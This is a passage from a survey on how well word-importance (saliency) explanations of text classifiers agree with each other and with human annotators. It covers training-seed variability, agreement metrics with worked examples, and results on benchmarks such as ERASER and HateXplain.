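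Kendall's tau is a harsh measure because it counts the order of two unimportant words as much as the order of two important ones. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the methods' average tau was 0.01, although most of them highlighted roughly the same words. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using agreement between methods to judge attention. They suggest instead having people check whether explanations match their intuition, but this tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

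Attribution methods can also be biased. To detect this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on meaningless strings of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so the top-scoring token should have appeared equally often in every position. On a recent version of BERT, however, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients spread the top scores more evenly but favoured full stops over commas. The patterns varied with the architecture and the training run, so the networks may have been biased too. But the networks can't be the only cause, because different methods gave different patterns for the same networks.

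Better methods are unlikely to eliminate all of this disagreement. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties all at once. They also argue that a conflict between two methods reveals something about the classifier only if both use the same baseline and the same definition of absence. Otherwise the conflict may only reflect those choices, as it does with "not good". Methods still differ in quality, and tests of faithfulness can expose bad ones.

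### What happens when the same classifier is trained again?

Even when the method for computing importance stays the same, the words it marks as important can change from one training run to the next. Developers usually make a text classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a network that has already learned from general text and training it further on one task. A number called the random seed controls the order of the training examples, the starting values of the layer that chooses the label, and which units the software temporarily switches off during training. Two networks that differ only in their seeds can be equally accurate and still have different saliency maps.

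Training randomness hardly affects the explanations when one word decides the label. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) used ten-word sentences that were the same except for one name, "John" in one class and "James" in the other. The LRP maps from 100 networks, all with perfect accuracy, were almost identical and showed high relevance only for the name.

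They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The networks still labelled every sentence correctly, but on sentences without "John" the similarity between maps fell to around 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. LRP can only score words that are in the text, so it had no deciding word to highlight. Harmless posts may cause the same problem for a hate speech classifier, because the lack of an insult often makes them harmless.

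### A hundred classifiers and 42 readers

People also explain the same label differently, so it is useful to know whether retrained classifiers vary more than people do. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, using the opening lines of ten French-language articles from Belgian media, five news and five opinion. They recruited 42 native French speakers, 26 of them journalism students. For each text, 41 or 42 of the participants chose a label and highlighted the words behind their choice, using three colours to mark words as slightly important, important or very important.

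The team fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French transformer, 100 times on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the random seed. They explained every prediction with LRP, which always gives the same map for the same network and text, so any differences between the maps came from training. All 100 classifiers gave the same label to eight of the ten texts. However, 57 labelled one opinion piece as news, although every reader recognised it as opinion. The team compared only explanations of the correct label.

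They measured similarity separately among people and among classifiers. They correlated each explanation with the average of the others in its group, then averaged these correlations. The score is 1 if all the explanations have the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It does not measure whether people and classifiers chose the same words.

A single explanation usually resembles a group average more than another single explanation, so the score can make individual explanations look more alike than they are. If every pair of classifiers were equally correlated, a score of 0.45 would mean a correlation of about 0.2 between any two of them, and a score of 0.7 would mean about 0.5.

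Bogaert and colleagues also varied how many words in each map they counted, keeping only a classifier's highest-scoring words and setting the rest to zero. Similarity among the classifiers rose as they kept more words, then levelled off. This happened at about 20 words for opinion texts, with a score between 0.4 and 0.5, and at about 60 words for news, with a score of 0.6 to 0.8.

The classifiers agreed more than the readers when every word counted, but the readers agreed more on the top word. Similarity fell for both groups when only the top word counted, but much more sharply for the classifiers. This is a problem for anyone who shows users only the top few words, since these are the least stable part of the map. The comparison is slightly uneven because a reader could mark several words as very important, and the team had to treat each in turn as the top word.

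The type of text also had opposite effects, with classifiers agreeing more on news, at least when all the words counted, and people agreeing slightly more on opinion. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that opinion writing contains clearer signals for readers, such as openly subjective language. In one opinion piece, people highlighted judgemental verbs such as *gausser* ("mock"), while the classifiers' maps gave more weight to connecting words such as *toutefois* ("however") and the beginnings and ends of sentences. In one news text, people picked out sources, dates and figures, while the maps gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb *commente* ("comments").

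Some of the contrast arises because people highlighted a few long stretches and left the rest blank, whereas LRP scored each token separately. Rounding the LRP scores to the same four levels as the human marks raised the classifiers' similarity for the top word and lowered it for the whole text, bringing both figures closer to the human ones. Bogaert and colleagues warn that rounding creates ties, which can raise a correlation without making the underlying reasoning more alike.

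Ten texts are too few to establish how news and opinion differ in general, and the study covers one task, one network and one attribution method. The team chose the ten from the 16 texts, out of an initial 60, that all 26 students had labeled the same way. These texts were therefore easy for people, which may have raised the agreement among readers. The classifiers all started from the same pre-trained network, so training from scratch might have produced more variation.

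The task also seems to make a difference. In Loncour and colleagues' study, LRP maps varied less between training runs when classifiers separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than when they separated French news from opinion. This may be because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, but the texts also differed in length and language.

A classifier's "important words" thus depend on both the attribution method and the training run, and so does any figure for its agreement with people. If a study finds that a classifier shares half of its top words with human readers, another method or seed could give a different figure even if every label stayed the same. Averaging the maps from many runs gives a steadier result, but it describes what this kind of training typically produces. Explaining a decision by one particular classifier still requires the map for that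 classifier.

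## How is agreement scored?

The agreement score between a set of human marks and a saliency map depends heavily on the measure. In the restaurant review "The food was cold but the waiter was wonderful", a human reader marks "waiter" and "wonderful", while the classifier's two highest occlusion scores are for "wonderful" and "but". Common measures give this example agreement scores from 0.33 to 0.93.

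### Comparing two sets of words

The simplest measures compare the classifier's top words with the reader's words as two sets. Precision is the share of the classifier's words that the reader also marked. Recall is the share of the reader's words that the classifier also chose. Both are 1/2 here. Token F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 + 0.5} = 0.50$$

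F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a classifier can't get a good score by choosing every word.

The sets share "wonderful" and together contain three words, so their intersection-over-union (IoU) is 1/3, or 0.33. On a single text, IoU and F1 always rank two saliency maps in the same order, but IoU is lower for partial matches.

Many papers also report "IoU-F1", a different measure. *ERASER* counts a predicted stretch of text as correct if its IoU with a human one is above 0.5, then computes F1 from these matches. This allows small differences in where a phrase starts or ends. If a person marks "the waiter was wonderful", a prediction of "waiter was wonderful" counts as correct because its IoU is 0.75, but "was wonderful" doesn't because its IoU is exactly 0.5.

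In the original example, "wonderful" matches and "but" doesn't, so the IoU-F1 is 0.50. But if a researcher treats all the marks in the text as one set, the IoU of 0.33 is below the threshold and the score is 0. The appendix by Muscato and colleagues gives another formula, 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which is equivalent to token F1. Their results list different values for the two measures, such as 0.539 and 0.651 for one classifier, so they presumably used the threshold described in their main text.

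Cohen's kappa also counts the words that both sides left out, then corrects for chance. The reader and the classifier agree on seven of the nine words: they both chose "wonderful" and both passed over six others. If each had picked two words at random, they would agree on a given word with probability (2/9)² + (7/9)² = 0.65. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

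$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.778 - 0.654}{1 - 0.654} = 0.36$$

Brandl and Eberle prefer kappa to F1 because F1 doesn't correct for chance and tends to be higher when people mark close to half the words. Kappa has a problem when one category is much more common than the other, because the agreement expected by chance rises. The documentation for GATE, a text-processing toolkit, suggests reporting agreement on each category alongside kappa. For the review, agreement is 0.50 on the chosen words (the same as F1) and 0.86 on the rest.

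### Comparing marks with a full ranking

A saliency map ranks all the words, so taking only the top two discards information. In the example, the classifier ranks "waiter" third, which is nearly right, but the set measures would give the same score if it ranked the word last.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. The two marked words and seven unmarked ones make 14 pairs. "Wonderful" outranks all seven unmarked words and "waiter" outranks all but "but", so the AUC is 13/14, or 0.93.

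Average precision goes down the ranking and records the precision at each marked word. "Wonderful" is first, where precision is 1/1. "Waiter" is third, where two of the three words so far are marked, so precision is 2/3. The average is 0.83. Another name for this measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), and *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, defines it as a sum of steps:

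$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.83$$

$P_n$ and $R_n$ are the precision and recall after the first $n$ words. Some software joins the points of the curve with straight lines instead, which gives 0.79 here.

Correlations require numbers, so words the reader marked are scored as one and the rest as zero. If each of the five words with almost no effect has an occlusion score of 0.01, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is 0.70. It depends heavily on the large score for "wonderful". The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores and is 0.68. Both correlations are better suited to graded human judgements than to binary marks, which leave most of the words tied.

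The table gives each score with signed and with absolute occlusion scores, followed by the average score for a random ranking.

| Measure | Signed scores | Absolute scores | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1, top two words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| IoU, top two words | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Cohen's kappa, top two words | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
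| Pearson correlation | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0 |

IoU is low because it covers only three words, and the reader and classifier disagree on two of them. AUC is high because ten of its 14 comparisons involve words such as "the" and "was", which most reasonable methods would rank low.

AUC and average precision also weight mistakes differently. With absolute scores, "waiter" is fourth. Moving it up to third adds 0.07 to the AUC and 0.08 to the average precision. Moving it from third to second adds another 0.07 to the AUC, but 0.17 to the average precision. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this holds in general. Swapping two neighbouring words that are in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises average precision more near the top.

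Their proof is relevant to the common advice to use precision-recall measures when positive cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can make performance on such data look better than it is. McDermott and colleagues reply that rarity alone does not make average precision the better measure, and that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter. Average precision is the better measure for a display that highlights only a few words, because mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most there.

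The choice of measure can change which system looks best. Muscato and colleagues compared ten versions of hate speech classifiers on *HateXplain*. Across these versions, IoU-F1 had a correlation of 0.78 with token F1 but only 0.01 with average precision. One version scored 0.141 on IoU-F1 and 0.745 on average precision, while another scored 0.495 and 0.239. Reporting several measures at least lets readers see such reversals, and *Less Is Moral* (2026) reports IoU-F1, token F1 and average precision.

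### When to keep the sign

Researchers should keep the sign if people marked only words that support the label. "Cold" counts against a positive label, so the reader had no reason to mark it. Ignoring the sign moves "cold" to second place, which lowers average precision from 0.83 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.93 to 0.86. The set measures don't change, because "cold" replaces "but" in the top two and the reader marked neither.

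Absolute scores make more sense if people marked everything that affected their decision, including evidence against the label. The instructions may not settle whether they did. When a mostly positive or mostly negative review included a remark of the opposite sentiment, some of Sen and colleagues' annotators marked evidence of both sentiments, while others marked only evidence of the prevailing one. In Climate-Fever, Brandl and Eberle avoided this ambiguity by recording supporting words as 1 and contradicting words as −1.

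The scores must also refer to the label that people explained. If people explain why a review is positive but the software computes scores for the negative label, every sign is reversed. Attention weights have no sign, so anyone comparing them with occlusion scores should report whether the occlusion scores kept their signs.

### Choices that change the score

The set measures need a cut-off, usually called $k$, for how many of the classifier's top words to keep. In the restaurant review, F1 is 0.67 with one word, 0.50 with two and 0.80 with three. Some researchers keep as many words as the person marked in that text, as Sen and colleagues did for one of their measures. Precision, recall and F1 are then always equal, and the classifier gets credit for choosing the right number of words even though it was given that number. *ERASER* instead uses the average length of the human rationales in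 each dataset when it has to turn scores into a set.

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) tested the effect of $k$ using a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With a fixed $k$, the plain gradient, LIME and a version of SHAP had the highest agreement in most comparisons with people and with other methods. The researchers then let $k$ vary by keeping only peaks, the tokens that scored higher than both neighbours and above the average for the text. This removed the advantage, mainly because integrated gradients and gradient times input improved. The average number of peaks ranged from 4.5 for SHAP to 7.3 for integrated gradients, while people marked about four words.

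*How to join word pieces.* People mark whole words, but many classifiers split words into pieces. Suppose a classifier splits "waiter" into "wait", with a score of 0.11, and "er", with a score of −0.05. Adding the scores gives 0.06, which ranks "waiter" below "but". Taking the higher score gives 0.11, which ranks "waiter" second and raises F1 from 0.50 to 1. Adding suits methods whose scores are meant to sum to the change in the output, though it can favour words with many pieces.

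Comparing phrases instead of words avoids some of these problems. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) give an example in which methods highlighted different pieces of "unloading", or different words in the same phrase. Much of the disagreement between methods disappeared when they compared phrases. But phrases are easier to match, since each text had about 24 tokens and only 15 phrases.

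Attribution methods can give high scores to punctuation and formatting tokens, as attention rollout does. In the same 2024 study, about 10% of the top four tokens were punctuation for three of the gradient-based methods. If a start-of-text marker ranked first in the restaurant review, "wonderful" would be second and "waiter" fourth, and average precision would fall from 0.83 to 0.50. Researchers can fairly remove markers that people never saw, but they should report how much of the total score they removed. Otherwise, a map with most of its weight on formatting could appear to have most of it on "wonderful".

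AUC and kappa depend on how long the text is and how much of it people marked. If the restaurant review contained another 91 words that the reader did not mark and the classifier ranked last, F1, IoU and average precision would stay the same, but AUC would rise from 0.93 to 0.99 and kappa from 0.36 to 0.49. On the scale Brandl and Eberle use to describe kappa, agreement would go from "fair" to "moderate" even though the reader and the classifier chose the same words as before. *F-measure* (2025), a statistical note, explains that kappa approaches F1 as the number of words neither side chose grows.

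The share of words marked affects F1 even when text length stays the same. If a person and a random process each mark 21% of the words, their expected F1 is about 0.21, rising to about 0.45 if each marks 45%. Chiang and Lee's annotators marked 21% of the words under one set of instructions and 45% under another, so the instructions alone can more than double the F1 expected by chance.

F1 scores can be averaged across texts or calculated once from the pooled words. Suppose a classifier chooses as many words as a person marked in each text, and matches all five in a short text but only four of 20 in a long one. The F1 scores are 1 and 0.20, so the average by text is 0.60. Pooling the words gives nine matches out of 25, or 0.36. Averaging by text gives short texts as much weight as long ones, while pooling lets long texts and heavily marked texts dominate.

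For Climate-Fever, Brandl and Eberle measured agreement between models and people by computing kappa for each claim and averaging the results. To measure agreement among people, they joined all the annotations before computing kappa, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They also scored only texts that the model had classified correctly. This is reasonable when people are explaining the correct label, but it means each model was scored on a different set of texts.

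### What to compare the score with

An agreement score means little without a random baseline. In *ERASER*, attention reached an average precision of 0.606 on common-sense questions, hardly better than the 0.594 that random scores reached. On articles about medical trials, its average precision was lower, at 0.506, but far above the 0.014 for random scores.

Chance agreement was also high when Sen and colleagues compared the kinds of words that people and networks chose, such as nouns and adjectives. One network's distribution had a correlation of 0.93 with people's on both 50-word and 200-word reviews, but randomly chosen words already reached 0.85 on the short reviews and 0.90 on the long ones. They subtracted the random score from the network's score and divided by the largest possible improvement over random, as kappa does. This gave 0.54 for the short reviews and 0.37 for the long ones.

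Simple rules are also useful baselines, since beating random words is easy. A list of sentiment words would pick "wonderful" and "cold" from the review and get an F1 of 0.50, the same as the classifier. Choosing the two words that are rarest in ordinary English would probably pick "waiter" and "wonderful" and score 1, even though this rule ignores sentiment. These rules could also do well on whole datasets, though one sentence is little evidence. About a quarter of the words that Sen and colleagues' annotators agreed on were adjectives, several times their share of the text. If a word list matches people as well as a classifier does, the classifier's score may only show that both it and people tend to pick descriptive words.

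The human ceiling provides an upper reference point only if people and classifiers are scored in the same way. Suppose a second reader marked "wonderful" and "but". Those marks only separate chosen words from unchosen ones, so AUC counts ties as half and gives the second reader 0.68. The classifier has the same top two words but gets 0.93 because its map also ranks "waiter" third. Sen and colleagues' AUC scores between people have this disadvantage because their annotators made binary marks. A fairer comparison would first reduce the classifier's map to a set of top words.

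*ERASER* has the opposite problem on three datasets. It compares each annotator with a majority vote that includes the annotator's own marks, which makes people look more consistent than they are.

### Hard and soft scoring

Hard scoring compares the classifier's scores with a yes-or-no target, usually the words that a majority marked. Soft scoring compares them with the share of people who marked each word. In the earlier example with three readers, the classifier's signed scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the majority target and 0.84 with the soft one. The soft correlation is higher mainly because the classifier and the soft target both rank "wonderful" above "waiter", while the majority target gives the two words the same value.

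Hard scoring is simple and allows comparison with most earlier work. It also suits a display that either highlights a word or doesn't, but the threshold is arbitrary.

Soft scoring keeps both the minority judgements and the careless marks that a majority vote discards. It needs several annotators per text to work well. With three annotators, each word can take only four values, so many words are tied. Kamp and colleagues broke ties at random in their 2023 study and acknowledged that this could add variation.

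Muscato and colleagues class average precision as a soft measure, which can be confusing. It uses the classifier's full ranking of words, but in its standard form it still needs a yes-or-no target from people. Where each person's marks are available, researchers can report both a hard score and a correlation with the soft target to show whether the result depends on how those marks were merged.

### What to report

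A report of agreement should state:

- the instructions to annotators, the number of annotators per text and the rule for merging their marks
- the classifier, the number of training runs and the attribution method, including the baseline and definition of a missing word that Sarpong and Commey want every study to specify
- the label that the scores explain and the treatment of negative scores
- the rule for joining word pieces and the treatment of punctuation and formatting tokens
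- the number of top words, the length of the texts and the share of words that people marked
- the exact formula, including any threshold, the unit of averaging and any texts left out
- the results for random words, a simple word list and another person under the same formula

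## How closely do classifiers match people on the standard benchmarks?

Classifiers agree with people most on short texts in which a few words make the label obvious. On these texts, a classifier and a person can agree almost as closely as two people do. On longer or more complicated texts, agreement is sometimes no better than chance. Most of the standard figures date from 2019 and 2020 and describe recurrent networks and early versions of BERT. The scores are out of date, but they still show which conditions make agreement easier.

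### Short reviews and long ones

The Yelp collection that Sen and colleagues built is useful for studying length because it has separate sets of 50-, 100- and 200-word reviews. They trained classifiers on each set, counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. They left out three-star reviews, which often have no clear sentiment.

The comparison covers three systems. Two are recurrent networks that weight words with attention; one reads from left to right, and the other reads in both directions. The third, a word selector, has one part that picks words and another that receives only those words and predicts the label. The table gives each system's AUC against each annotator's marks, averaged over the three annotators, with 0.5 meaning no similarity.

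| Compared with a person's marks | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Two-directional network | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| One-directional network | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Word selector | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

On 50-word reviews, the two-directional network's AUC is only 0.05 below a second person's. The real gap is probably larger, because AUC penalises yes-or-no marks like the second person's. It also penalises the word selector's marks for this reason, and the selector's training rewarded it for choosing adjacent words.

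The two networks with attention differed much more in the words they weighted than in the labels they gave. On the short reviews, the two-directional network labelled 93% correctly and the one-directional network 91%. Sen and colleagues attribute the difference in words to the two-directional network having information from both sides of a word, as a person does. This is plausible because attention weights the network's internal state at each word, and in a one-directional network that state covers only the text so far. In "The food was cold but the waiter was wonderful", a one-directional network's state at "cold" covers only the first four words, while its state at "wonderful" covers the whole sentence. Such a network can therefore do well by weighting late positions, whatever words are there.

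The other two measures support the idea that the one-directional network weighted the wrong words. In 50-word negative reviews, people marked about one positive word for every five negative ones, and the two-directional network picked almost the same ratio. The one-directional network picked more than two positive words for every negative one, although it usually got the label right. The two-directional network also picked nearly the same mix of nouns, adjectives and other parts of speech as people did. Its chance-corrected score for this on the short reviews was 0.91, compared with 0.54 for the one-directional network.

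By 200 words, the two-directional network had lost nearly all of this advantage. Its parts-of-speech score fell to 0.36, about the same as the one-directional network's, and both labelled 88% of the reviews correctly. Sen and colleagues suggest that long reviews have a less obvious main opinion and more conflicting remarks. These difficulties affect people too, but agreement between people fell by only 0.04, half as much as the two-directional network's agreement with them, so harder texts explain only part of the fall. The one-directional network's agreement with people was already low and didn't fall further.

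### Length is only part of the explanation

*ERASER* combines seven English datasets whose texts range from single sentences to full medical articles, and it tests two kinds of system. Selectors pick out part of a text and classify the text from that part alone. Most of them were trained on human rationales. The other systems use the whole text to classify it, and attention, gradients or LIME then score the words.

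The table gives the highest token F1 that any selector reached, the token F1 for people, and the highest average precision for word scores. The human figures for BoolQ, film reviews and e-SNLI are somewhat too high because they were measured against the majority vote.

| Collection and task | Average tokens | Best selector | People | Best word scores | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference: what a medical trial found | 4,761 | 0.47 | not measured | 0.51 (attention) | 0.01 |
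| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia pages | 3,583 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.53 (attention) | 0.07 |
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 774 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.42 (attention) | 0.26 |
| FEVER: whether a source supports a claim | 327 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.29 (LIME) | 0.24 |
| MultiRC: whether an answer fits a passage | 303 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.24 (attention) | 0.19 |
| CoS-E: common-sense questions | 28 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 (attention) | 0.59 |
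| e-SNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.51 (LIME) | 0.36 |

Agreement doesn't rise steadily down the table, so text length can't be the only factor. The best selector nearly matched people on FEVER, where the texts are more than ten times as long as the common-sense questions. FEVER's rationales are whole sentences and this selector picks whole sentences, so one correct choice matches many words at once. The same selector had a token F1 of only 0.15 on film reviews, where people had marked phrases. The best selector on film reviews was trained without human rationales, but it could choose any words in the text.

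Scores for single words matched people's choices poorly on FEVER. Attention did slightly worse than random, even though the classifier judged the claims well (F1 of 0.87). Checking a claim means comparing it with a sentence, and often no single word in that sentence is decisive. A year such as "1987" can support one claim and refute another, whereas "wonderful" in a review almost always points to the same label.

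On the two longest collections, the results also depended heavily on the attribution method. Attention found much of the marked evidence, while the gradient and LIME did no better than random on the same networks. A researcher using only LIME would have concluded that these classifiers ignored the evidence people rely on.

Hate speech is closer to reviews, because a few words often stand out. For *HateXplain*, Mathew and colleagues collected posts by searching for terms on existing lists of abusive language. They tried out 621 crowdworkers and kept 253, who marked between five and six words per hateful or offensive post. The average post in the collection has 23 words. The three content words marked most often in hateful posts appear in 30% of those posts, and the figure for offensive posts is 47%.

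BERT's attention reached an average precision of 0.78 on these posts. The paper gives no random baseline, but the share of marked words suggests one of roughly 0.23. BERT correctly labeled posts as hateful, offensive or normal only 69% of the time. Posts that people considered normal came from the same searches as the others, so people and BERT could both focus on a listed word that didn't settle the label. A classifier can therefore agree well with people on the words and still get many labels wrong.

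These results suggest that people and classifiers agree more easily when the evidence is in individual words than when it is in how sentences relate. None of the collections tests this directly, since they also differ in length, difficulty and instructions. In e-SNLI, for example, the instructions partly determined which words annotators marked. They had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the sentences contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second sentence if the pair was neutral.

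### Do more accurate classifiers match people better?

Mathew and colleagues' first results are mixed. The table shows how well each classifier's attention agrees with people's judgments. For measures that need a set of words, it uses the five with the highest attention weights. Two of the classifiers also learned from the words people marked.

| Classifier | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | Average precision |
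|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| Recurrent network, also trained on marks | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 |
| BERT, also trained on marks | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 |

Of the two classifiers that learned only from labels, BERT was more accurate and matched people better on token F1 and average precision. It did worse on IoU-F1, which would happen if its top five words were scattered through the post instead of forming the phrases that people marked. The BERT version also trained on people's marks was the most accurate classifier overall, but the recurrent network with the same extra training matched people better on every measure of agreement.

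Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) studied this question in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They tested BERT, a recurrent network and a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words, on e-SNLI, film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. They trained each architecture five times and averaged the results.

BERT was the most accurate on all three tasks and agreed most with people on e-SNLI and film reviews. On tweets, the convolutional network agreed more with people, with an average precision of 0.82 against BERT's 0.77, although BERT's F1 for the labels was 0.05 higher. This result, from the paper's results table, contradicts the statement in the paper's text that the other two models always agreed less with people than BERT did. On e-SNLI, the recurrent network labelled slightly better than the convolutional one,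 with an F1 of 0.79 against 0.77, but agreed less with people, at 0.51 against 0.60.

*ERASER* has a similar reversal on the common-sense questions, where one selector answered 48% correctly and had a token F1 of 0.33, while another answered only 34% correctly and had a token F1 of 0.52. So accuracy is a poor guide to agreement with people, at least among classifiers that have all learned something about the task.

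An untrained classifier can still agree with people slightly more than random scores do. Atanasova and colleagues also computed saliency maps for networks with random weights. On film reviews, an untrained recurrent network had an average precision of 0.107 and a trained one 0.110, compared with 0.079 for random scores. Almost all of the trained network's small advantage therefore existed before training. The network's structure may favour certain positions or kinds of word that people also happen to mark. BERT's advantage came from training, which raised its score on the same reviews from 0.079 to 0.193.

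### Which attribution methods come closest?

Atanasova and colleagues compared six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LIME, occlusion, and an approximation of Shapley values. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that ignores negative signals on the way back through the network. The table shows the method with the highest average precision in each case.

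| Task | Random scores | BERT | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.30 | gradient times input, 0.62 | plain gradient, 0.60 | gradient times input, 0.51 |
| Film reviews | 0.08 | gradient times input, 0.19 | LIME, 0.13 | gradient times input, 0.11 |
| Tweets | 0.57 | gradient times input, 0.77 | plain gradient, 0.82 | a gradient method, 0.71 |

A gradient method scored highest in eight of the nine cases, but the best one depended on the network, and the leading methods often had very close scores. For BERT on e-SNLI, for example, the three best gradient methods scored between 0.615 and 0.624.

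The method of combining the gradient's many values for each word into a single score made a much larger difference. Atanasova and colleagues tried both the average of the values and their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares). For gradient times input on BERT, switching from size to average lowered the score on e-SNLI from 0.62 to 0.36. LIME, occlusion and the Shapley approximation all scored between 0.46 and 0.54 there, so gradient times input was the best of the four methods with size and the worst with the average.

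The average puts the words in the same order as the standard sum. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. Positive and negative values can also cancel out. Using their size instead avoids this but loses the sign.

The ranking also did not hold in other studies. On e-SNLI, with networks built on BERT, *ERASER* reported a higher score for LIME (0.51) than for the gradient (0.42), while Atanasova and colleagues reported the reverse (0.47 for LIME and 0.61 for the gradient). On *HateXplain*, attention scored slightly higher than LIME for BERT and slightly lower for the recurrent network. These results show that published rankings can depend on steps that a short description of the method leaves out, and they don't support choosing one method for every classifier.

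Software toolkits now make such comparisons routine. *ferret* (2022) took its three agreement measures, IoU, token F1 and average precision, from *ERASER*. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) offers eight attribution methods and includes the film review, *HateXplain* and e-SNLI datasets. It can also have a language model describe the scores in words, with instructions not to explain the classifier's decision itself. This lowers the risk of an invented explanation.

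As a demonstration, Dhaini and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, on film reviews. SHAP agreed best with people, with a token F1 of 0.32 and an average precision of 0.29. The other seven methods had almost identical token F1 scores, from 0.293 to 0.297. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything and that users should choose by the quality they care about. This is sensible advice, but seven quite different methods got nearly the same score, so it is unclear whether any of them does better than chance.

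### Why the scores are hard to compare

Dhaini and colleagues' demonstration has no random baseline, and other studies' baselines for the same film-review collection differ. Random scores had an average precision of 0.26 in *ERASER* and 0.08 in Atanasova and colleagues' study. The original annotators had not necessarily marked every supporting phrase. *ERASER* had new annotators mark all of them in the test reviews, so random scores hit a marked word more often. Seven of Dhaini and colleagues' eight methods did slightly worse than random if they were tested against the fuller marks, but all eight did about three times as well as random if they were tested against the original ones.

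Chance also explains some of the differences between tasks. BERT's average precision is 0.77 on tweets and 0.62 on e-SNLI, but people marked about half the words in each tweet, so scoring words at random already gave 0.57 there. Correcting for chance in the same way as kappa gives 0.47 for both tasks. Film reviews still score much lower, at 0.12. They are also much longer, averaging 835 tokens against about 20 for tweets and 27 for e-SNLI, so the corrected scores are still consistent with agreement falling as texts get longer.

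Newer figures for *HateXplain* are higher, but they don't show steady progress. BERT's token F1 was 0.50 in the original paper. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* reports 0.60 for attention, with integrated gradients second, and the best classifier that Muscato and colleagues list has 0.68. Both newer studies used human marks in training. *Training-Time Explainability* also uses the union of the annotators' marks and keeps every word whose score passes a threshold, instead of the top five. It tried six thresholds, from 0.001 to 0.5, and found that agreement depended on how it converted word scores into a set of words. Any of these changes could raise the F1 without a better attribution method.

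Studies can also differ in the texts and labels they average over. Atanasova and colleagues computed each saliency map for the correct label, even when the classifier predicted another. In those cases, their score compares people's reasons with the classifier's evidence for a label it didn't predict. Sen and colleagues' AUC scores can't be converted directly to average precision or F1, so their Yelp results can show how agreement changes with text length, but not whether Yelp classifiers match people better than hate speech classifiers do.

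### What experts make of the highlights

Overlap scores don't measure whether the highlighted words would convince anyone. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, asked a legal expert to judge the words. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They first had to correct the labels. In one earlier collection, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as having no violation had the correct label, and the court had declared most of the others inadmissible.

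Two methods, MaRC and ISR, then extracted passages from ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. MaRC learns which parts of a text it can hide without changing the prediction, and keeps the rest. ISR tries several attribution methods and passage lengths on each text and keeps the combination with the largest effect on the prediction. A different expert, who knew that the court had found a violation in each case, also chose passages. The judging expert saw only the extracted passages and decided whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

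ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. MaRC still did well on automatic tests of faithfulness, scoring 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness (higher is better for both), compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random choices.

The main complaint was that the passages made no sense. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or dates without their events, and some stopped just before the important fact. The expert who chose passages by hand mostly took whole paragraphs that kept the order of events. MaRC extracted more text than the expert (5,183 tokens versus 3,959 across the ten cases), so the problem was not a lack of text.

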